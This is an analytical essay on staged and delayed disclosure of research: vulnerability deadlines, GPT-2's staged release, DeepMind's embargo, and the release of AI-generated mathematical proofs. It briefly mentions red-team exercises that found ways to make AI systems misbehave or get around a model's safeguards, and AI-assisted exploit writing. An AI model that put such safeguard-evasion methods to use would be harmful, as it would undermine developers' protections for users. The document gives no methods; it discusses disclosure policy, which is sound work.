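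Before Project Zero existed, its researchers spent more than a decade letting software makers choose when flaws would be disclosed. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), a policy account that has since been updated. Under Project Zero's deadlines, makers had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time as of July 2025.

That figure reflects some extensions to the deadline. Since February 2015, a maker that nearly had a fix ready could get another 14 days. Of the 1,927 flaws counted from then on, makers fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) within the extra 14. Project Zero published the remaining 60 (3%) without a fix. It had granted longer extensions in only ten cases. The longest was for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which took 216 days.

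Project Zero credits the deadlines for the improvement, and one maker responded 40% faster over seven years. But there was no comparison group, and the team acknowledges that some makers prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, an advantage that would disappear if everyone set one.

The team keeps the group that knows about a flaw very small. It generally refuses to tell other organisations, even those the flaw affects, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A trusted group of several hundred AI researchers could have the same problems.

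Project Zero is much less worried about revealing that a flaw exists. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would name the affected product and the date the deadline expires within about a week of reporting a flaw. Attackers learn little from this because all complex software has flaws. Flerov, by contrast, learned a lot from the physicists' silence because he hadn't known that anyone was taking a bomb seriously. News that the invented laboratory's method works would be closer to Flerov's case, since rivals don't know that so large a saving is possible.

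### Shorter deadlines since AI began finding flaws

In November 2026 Project Zero announced that its 90-day deadline for disclosing bugs would fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives the reasons. AI helps attackers find flaws and makes it more likely that several people will find the same one within the 90 days. Attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so Project Zero has dropped the extra month it used to give users to install a fix.

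Three days later Anthropic announced its own cut, for similar reasons. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaces 90 days with 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws Anthropic reports on or after 1 January 2027.

Some recent cases support their reasoning. The security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. In another case, a researcher had agreed with the makers of several versions of Linux to keep a flaw secret for five days. Other people who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it within hours, before any of the makers had a patch.

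The rediscovery formula shows how much a shorter deadline lowers the risk that someone else finds a flaw before the deadline. If others take a year on average to find a flaw, the chance that someone finds it within 90 days is 22%. If AI cuts the average to 60 days, that chance rises to 78%, and shortening the deadline to 30 days lowers it to 39%. These averages are invented, but they show why a deadline that was once short enough to keep most flaws secret might now be too long. But a shorter deadline helps users only if the makers can produce a fix in time.

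Many maintainers may not be able to patch flaws by a deadline. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws found by its models in free, publicly available software, and knew of patches for only 629, or 12%. This can't be compared directly with Project Zero's 95.5%, because many of the reports were recent and some were sent without an independent check that the flaw was real. Anthropic's 90-day deadline was also evidently less firm than it looked, since some serious flaws were still unpublished after it passed and Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days.

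In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that the shorter deadlines will cause the people who maintain software to burn out and give up. Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws, and that they might have to neglect more dangerous ones to meet its deadlines. This is partly why Project Zero is phasing the change in over more than a year.

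Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about judging each case. Anthropic sets the deadline by severity, while Project Zero argues that attackers are no likelier to find a severe flaw than a minor one (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*). That is true, but a severe flaw does more damage if they find it, which is a reason to fix it sooner. Project Zero also opposes judging each case because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and can no longer negotiate with the makers over each one. By contrast, OpenAI left its timelines open-ended by default in June 2025 because it expected complex flaws to need more time and closer collaboration (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025).

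### Recognising danger and repairing it

These fields differ in whether reviewers could recognise a danger before publication, and in whether anyone could use the delay to repair the weakness.

| Case | Rule | Could reviewers recognise the danger? | Could anyone use the delay for repairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers from 1940 | A committee checks papers on one subject | Yes, for the subject as a whole | No, although the Allies gained time to build their own bomb |
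| Nuclear weapons since 1946 | Secret until officials release it | Usually | No |
| Cryptography in the 1980s | Voluntary review of each paper | Partly, but the reviewer had little reason to weigh the benefits | Sometimes, by replacing a weak cipher |
| H5N1 papers | An advisory board judges each paper | Yes, though experts disagreed about how great it was | Only slowly, through vaccines and surveillance |
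| AI-designed proteins | Tiered access to data and code | Yes | Yes, by updating the screening software |
| Software flaws | The same deadline for every flaw | Yes, since researchers report only what they have identified as a flaw | Yes, and until recently usually within 90 days |

The 90-day deadline in software security looks like the best precedent for a general rule, but it covers only results that someone has already identified as dangerous, not every paper about software. To copy this rule, AI researchers would first have to pick out the dangerous results, which is the difficulty a general rule is supposed to avoid.

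The length of a limited-sharing stage depends most on whether the weakness can be repaired, and how quickly. Project Zero could defend its 90-day limit because software makers fixed 85% of flaws in that time, and it had a reason to shorten the limit when attackers got faster. Nobody could repair the world's vulnerability to nuclear weapons, so there was never an obvious date for releasing their designs, and the law doesn't set one.

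Some AI results resemble software flaws. If a researcher finds a way around one model's safeguards, its developer can work on a fix, so a deadline of a few weeks makes sense. The invented laboratory's method is more like the fission papers. There is nothing to repair, so a delay is useful only if someone has another plan for the time. The physicists who withheld their results in 1940 soon had one, because their side was trying to build the bomb first. An AI laboratory that wants to slow the race would need a different plan, such as giving governments time to agree on limits.

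## What AI laboratories and governments have done

AI laboratories have limited the sharing of their work several times since 2019, nearly always for one model or one batch of results at a time. One of the earliest attempts is the best documented.

### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The company had trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, and it could continue almost any opening at length. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses OpenAI feared, including misleading news, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller model, but held back the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

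OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many groups could do so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It also wrote that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI as a whole, which helps to explain why it published the paper.

In May, OpenAI adopted a staged release. The table lists each version's size in parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights.

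| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | The paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of the models' output and part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A technical report and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

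OpenAI promised in February to discuss its strategy again in six months, but it set no date for the full release and made a new judgement at each stage. Before the May release, it considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each version, how soon others would publish something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. It concluded that many groups could already train a model as capable as the one it was about to release.

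Meanwhile, four research organisations studied the full GPT-2 model under agreements with OpenAI. A group at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the small final increase made the company more willing to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same.

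Nine months of limited sharing taught OpenAI a good deal about the danger but didn't produce a reliable way to detect machine-written text. Its own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, while the company thought a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If machines write one article in a hundred, and a detector classifies 95% of both human and machine articles correctly, only 16% of the articles it flags will be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the share rises to 91%.

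OpenAI released the full model anyway. By then other groups had published larger models, and OpenAI wanted to complete the staged release as a test case. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", but this is hard to interpret because the delay may have prevented some misuse, or the model may never have been good enough to attract much.

### Who else had GPT-2

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Several organisations copied OpenAI's caution. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided not to release the large version, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator. But coordination was awkward because people had to speak candidly about unreleased systems and often didn't know whom to contact at other organisations.

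One student, Connor Leahy, built his own version and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI. He later became head of Conjecture, the company with the three levels of secrecy. In August 2019, within days of OpenAI's half-size release, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size replica that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

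OpenAI's limited-sharing stage therefore lasted almost nine months but kept a model of that size from the public for only about six. Once two people had published a replica, the other groups' decisions to hold theirs back mattered much less.

Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and academics complained that they couldn't check its claims. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, examines the episode and two later attempts to control how AI researchers share their work, using 42 interviews with people in the field between 2019 and 2021. He found some minor successes but slow progress overall, with resistance from researchers and from the institutions that reformers were trying to change.

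Shevlane traces much of the difficulty to how the field publishes. Once a paper is out, its authors can expect citations but have no say in how others use the idea. Researchers also share code and models as evidence for their papers. Powerful software therefore gets what Shevlane calls "diplomatic immunity", because people treat it as scientific knowledge even though anyone can download and use it. Staged release depends on other groups' cooperation, which nobody in this system can require. Forty-two interviews can't show how common each attitude was, but the replicas of GPT-2 fit his account.

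### DeepMind's six-month embargo

Google DeepMind introduced something closer to a general rule, for commercial reasons. It began holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from one *Financial Times* article of 1 April 2025, based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the article's main passages.

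Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to share ideas that competitors could use, or results that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals. A current researcher could not imagine the company now publishing its 2017 papers on the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, including those of Google's competitors.

Other outlets repeated the story with more details from the same article. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* mentions papers that management blocked entirely. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that researchers said the company had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that the changes help researchers by telling them early what they can expect to publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.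 Both accounts could be true, since a company can publish hundreds of papers and still delay the few that matter most to its rivals.

Carlini (2025), a researcher who left DeepMind, had described something similar a month earlier in *Career Update*. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through, whatever the rules. He didn't mention an embargo, and he kept the details of his complaints private. Carlini, who studies the security of AI systems, argued that research on their flaws should be open by default because no organisation can work out alone how to make them safe.

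Carlini moved to Anthropic, where staff at every level told him that they treat safety work as research and publish it, but don't publish work on training better models. He acknowledged that he had received some special treatment and that another researcher might not get the same assurances.

DeepMind's embargo ends after six months, while many proposals for AI have no fixed end. But nobody outside Google sees the paper during that time, so outsiders can't check the result or prepare for its effects. If others take six months on average to find the same thing, the embargo gains Google a little under four months, which may be enough for a company that wants to sell a product first.

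The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reported that Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, feared the new rules would stop projects like AlphaFold from being shared so readily. AlphaFold is DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and the company had already become more guarded about it by May 2024, when *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the code. Scientists protested, and DeepMind released the code for academic use that November, also after a six-month delay.

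If a general rule required every AI laboratory to keep its papers within a small group for half a year, nobody could distinguish a company that was being careful from one that was protecting its market. Many companies don't need such a rule to hide their motives, since over half of those in Ioannidis's preprint had never led a scientific paper.

### Access to a model and access to research

In 2019 OpenAI explained GPT-2 in a paper but at first withheld the model. After GPT-2, it stopped releasing the weights of its best models. It let customers use GPT-3 over the internet from 2020, and most leading laboratories now offer their models this way. Customers can get answers from such a model without learning how the company trained it.

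The limited releases of 2026 restricted who could use a finished model. Anthropic chose the organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview, so that defenders could look for flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. For GPT-5.6, the US government was to approve OpenAI's customers one at a time, according to the staff memo that Hashim quoted. A company that chooses who gets access can favour its partners and customers, while government officials have no product to sell but can favour domestic firms or punish a company that has annoyed them.

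In both cases, the developer kept the weights on its own computers, which makes a limited release much easier to maintain than secrecy about an idea, though weights can still leak. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service ahead of a planned release of the weights. Someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The same paper estimates that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks, and sometimes years, so a leak that early leaves hardly any time for it.

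Access to models also affects who can do research. In autumn 2026, OpenAI used a model that was unavailable outside the company to solve hundreds of open problems in mathematics. The company then had to decide how to release the answers.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

OpenAI's mathematical results are a useful comparison because the company tried several ways of releasing them within two months. Mathematicians worried that the proofs might be wrong or fail to credit earlier work, and that nobody would understand them, but there was little argument about misuse.

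On 8 September OpenAI published its model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that OpenAI released a written paper and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

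OpenAI said it put the model to work on the Millennium problems, and spent millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing a rumour that Anthropic had solved at least one of them (Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). OpenAI didn't need to know Anthropic's method to decide that the search was worth the money.

Twenty-five leading mathematicians then signed an open letter complaining that laboratories often announced solutions in a rush, leaving no time to write them up properly or cite the work they drew on, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. OpenAI gave even less detail in its next announcement, on 21 September, when it said that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems but not which ones. The company explained in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians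 and that it wanted outside advice on how to inform the field.

OpenAI asked several mathematicians to form an external board, but they preferred to set up their own group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members are unpaid. According to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the group will advise any AI company but has no power over a company's decisions. One member, the mathematician Martin Hairer, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that the members had signed nothing limiting what they could say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

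The group asked mathematicians what responsible release would mean and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends publishing significant results as soon as possible. It asks laboratories to:

- search the literature and cite earlier ideas, even if the model found them independently;
- write each proof in the style of an ordinary mathematical paper;
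- put the results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls;
- name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of its reasoning and the cost of the computing;
- have a computer check the proofs, unless this would cause unacceptable delay;
- explain how they chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve.

The group also wanted laboratories to help pay for the work of understanding the results, with existing nonprofit institutions deciding how to spend the money. It opened with a more basic objection to laboratories testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use.

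On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of related results. It had given an AI model about 4,000 problems. It followed some of the advice by publishing summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and statistics on the problems attempted. But it left out the prompts and the model's name, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and it put the manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It warned that some of the proofs that had not been checked by computer might contain errors.

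The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

Mathematicians had now criticised OpenAI for rushing, for withholding and for publishing too much. It announced results in September that nobody could check, then published more in October than anybody could read. The complaints are largely consistent, because both times OpenAI took public credit first and left other people to work out what the results were worth. A delay of a month or two would have helped only if somebody had used it to improve the manuscripts.

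### The Yang–Mills committee

Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes how OpenAI announced further results on 26 October and released them in three different ways.

| Subject | What the public received that day | What the outside experts were to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: a conjecture about waves | The full manuscript | Anyone could study and explain it |
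| Computer science: the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | The full manuscript | A chosen group would write explanations |
| Physics: the existence of Yang–Mills theory and related theories | An announcement | A chosen group would decide when to release the proofs |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a widely held assumption about the minimum time any program needs to solve certain logic problems. Hundreds of papers relied on it, in fields from databases to computational biology. Its original proposers joined the group that would explain why it was false, and everyone else could read the proof at the same time.

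Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists already trust it because its predictions match experiments, but nobody had proved that it makes mathematical sense. OpenAI gave its 1,147-page proof to five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The committee held back this proof, which would change little outside mathematics and theoretical physics, while the result with possible practical uses came out immediately.

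OpenAI said it waited because the work was long and complex, in an explanation the mathematician Peter Woit quotes in a blog post, *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. The model produced the written proof on 9 September, and OpenAI postponed release until it had a Lean version, which it finished on 16 October. A day after the announcement, AGMAI called for immediate release, arguing that there was "no scientific reason" for further delay because the Lean version was complete (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026).

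The committee wanted to check the proof first. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Although a computer can confirm that a proof is valid, people have to check that it proves the intended result. Such checks had already been needed for the Navier–Stokes proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that its Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper, though Hansen thought the code did contain a solution.

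On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied with the main Yang–Mills proof and published about a million lines of Lean code. It still withheld the written version, which its members did not claim to understand fully. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that they gave no reason at the time.

Keeping the written proof secret after the code's release achieved very little. Within hours, other groups were using AI agents to turn the code into their own explanations and publishing them, as Woit noted in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. A laboratory that plans to restrict one version of a result therefore has to consider how easily someone could reconstruct it from another.

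On 25 November the committee released everything it had, 77 days after the model wrote the proof and 30 days after OpenAI announced it. Douglas and colleagues defended the check in a statement that day. The theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI's material didn't properly credit the earlier work the proof built on. The members concluded that a group like theirs should hold such material for a short, fixed period and then release it with an assessment.

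Woit disagreed in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, arguing that OpenAI had already announced what it had proved, so withholding the documents mainly stopped experts from challenging the announcement. He thought the announcement was misleading because OpenAI had spoken of a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, but the construction had no Higgs field, an essential part of that model. He also argued that the official statement of the prize problem excludes this kind of existence proof. The committee had judged that the proof met the first part of the problem. The second part, proving that the theory predicts no massless particles, remains open.

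The committee's check was worth doing because it found a weakness in the formal statement and missing credits, but it may not have required secrecy. On 25 November the committee released the remaining material marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems, and it could have done the same in October. If OpenAI wanted the physicists to finish first, it could have delayed the announcement too. That would have avoided a month of claims that nobody could test, although rumours might have spread anyway. Woit wrote that some people at a physics workshop the week before the announcement already knew what was coming and couldn't discuss it openly.

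Immediate publication also has drawbacks. Two other researchers, Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman, had been posting their work on Yang–Mills theory publicly as they went. According to Woit, their proof of the four-dimensional case was tens of thousands of unchecked pages long, and he considered it useless in that form.

By the end of November, all of OpenAI's physics material was public. The committee was still assessing the parts that go beyond pure Yang–Mills theory, and Woit described those assessments as highly incomplete.

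### Who decides, and in whose interest

The physicists ended their delay because they had come to doubt their authority. Douglas and colleagues wrote that the group applying a policy of delay should not also set it. They wanted physicists to settle the policy in an open discussion, preferably organised by a professional society, and promised not to delay any more releases until then.

AI companies usually do both jobs themselves, and they often have an interest in the outcome. DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons is one example. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that, according to four people close to the matter, OpenAI had become hesitant to publish economic research on AI's negative effects. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left, told colleagues that the economic research team was caught between rigorous analysis and advocating for OpenAI. The company answered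 that it had widened the scope of the team's work. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as raise problems.

Kwon's answer doesn't really address the complaint, because a company can work on solutions and still publish its evidence about the problem. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI suppressed a sound study or dropped a poor one. Anthropic's cuts to METR's evidence are similarly hard to judge, because the company gave both a commercial and a safety reason for them, and readers of the public version can't tell which reason applied to which deletion.

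Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model as a public "preview" in 2025 and published a six-page safety summary three weeks later. British lawmakers wrote to the company, calling the delay a breach of a commitment it had made at an international summit. They also complained that the summary had no substantial detail on outside testing, and that Google would not confirm whether government agencies had taken part. A spokesperson said the company stood by its approach, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The public had the model before the safety information, which is the reverse of what a limited-sharing stage should achieve.

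Governments also have political reasons to withhold research. In October 2024 a few dozen researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards body. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. *Wired* revealed in August 2025 that the institute had written a report on the exercise but never published it. People familiar with the work said that officials feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A short delay might have been reasonable while developers fixed the weaknesses. But when a delay is political, fixing the weaknesses does not end it, and companies that could have used the findings to test their own systems did not receive them.

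Mathematicians and physicists have begun to worry about whom they can trust with their ideas. Woit reports in *Getting Access* that some sessions at the physics workshop were for academics only. Many participants feared that people connected to the AI companies would take their ideas and develop them with better models and far more computing power. He had also heard that a small group of American physicists was arranging preferred access to the companies' models for itself. This second report is hearsay, but any trusted group is likely to have the same problem, because its members gain an advantage over their colleagues and depend on the company's goodwill to keep it.

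*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access to a model, so that auditors wouldn't have to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. The Yang–Mills committee had some of that independence, because OpenAI let it decide when to release the proofs. But OpenAI had convened the committee and announced the result before the members finished checking it.
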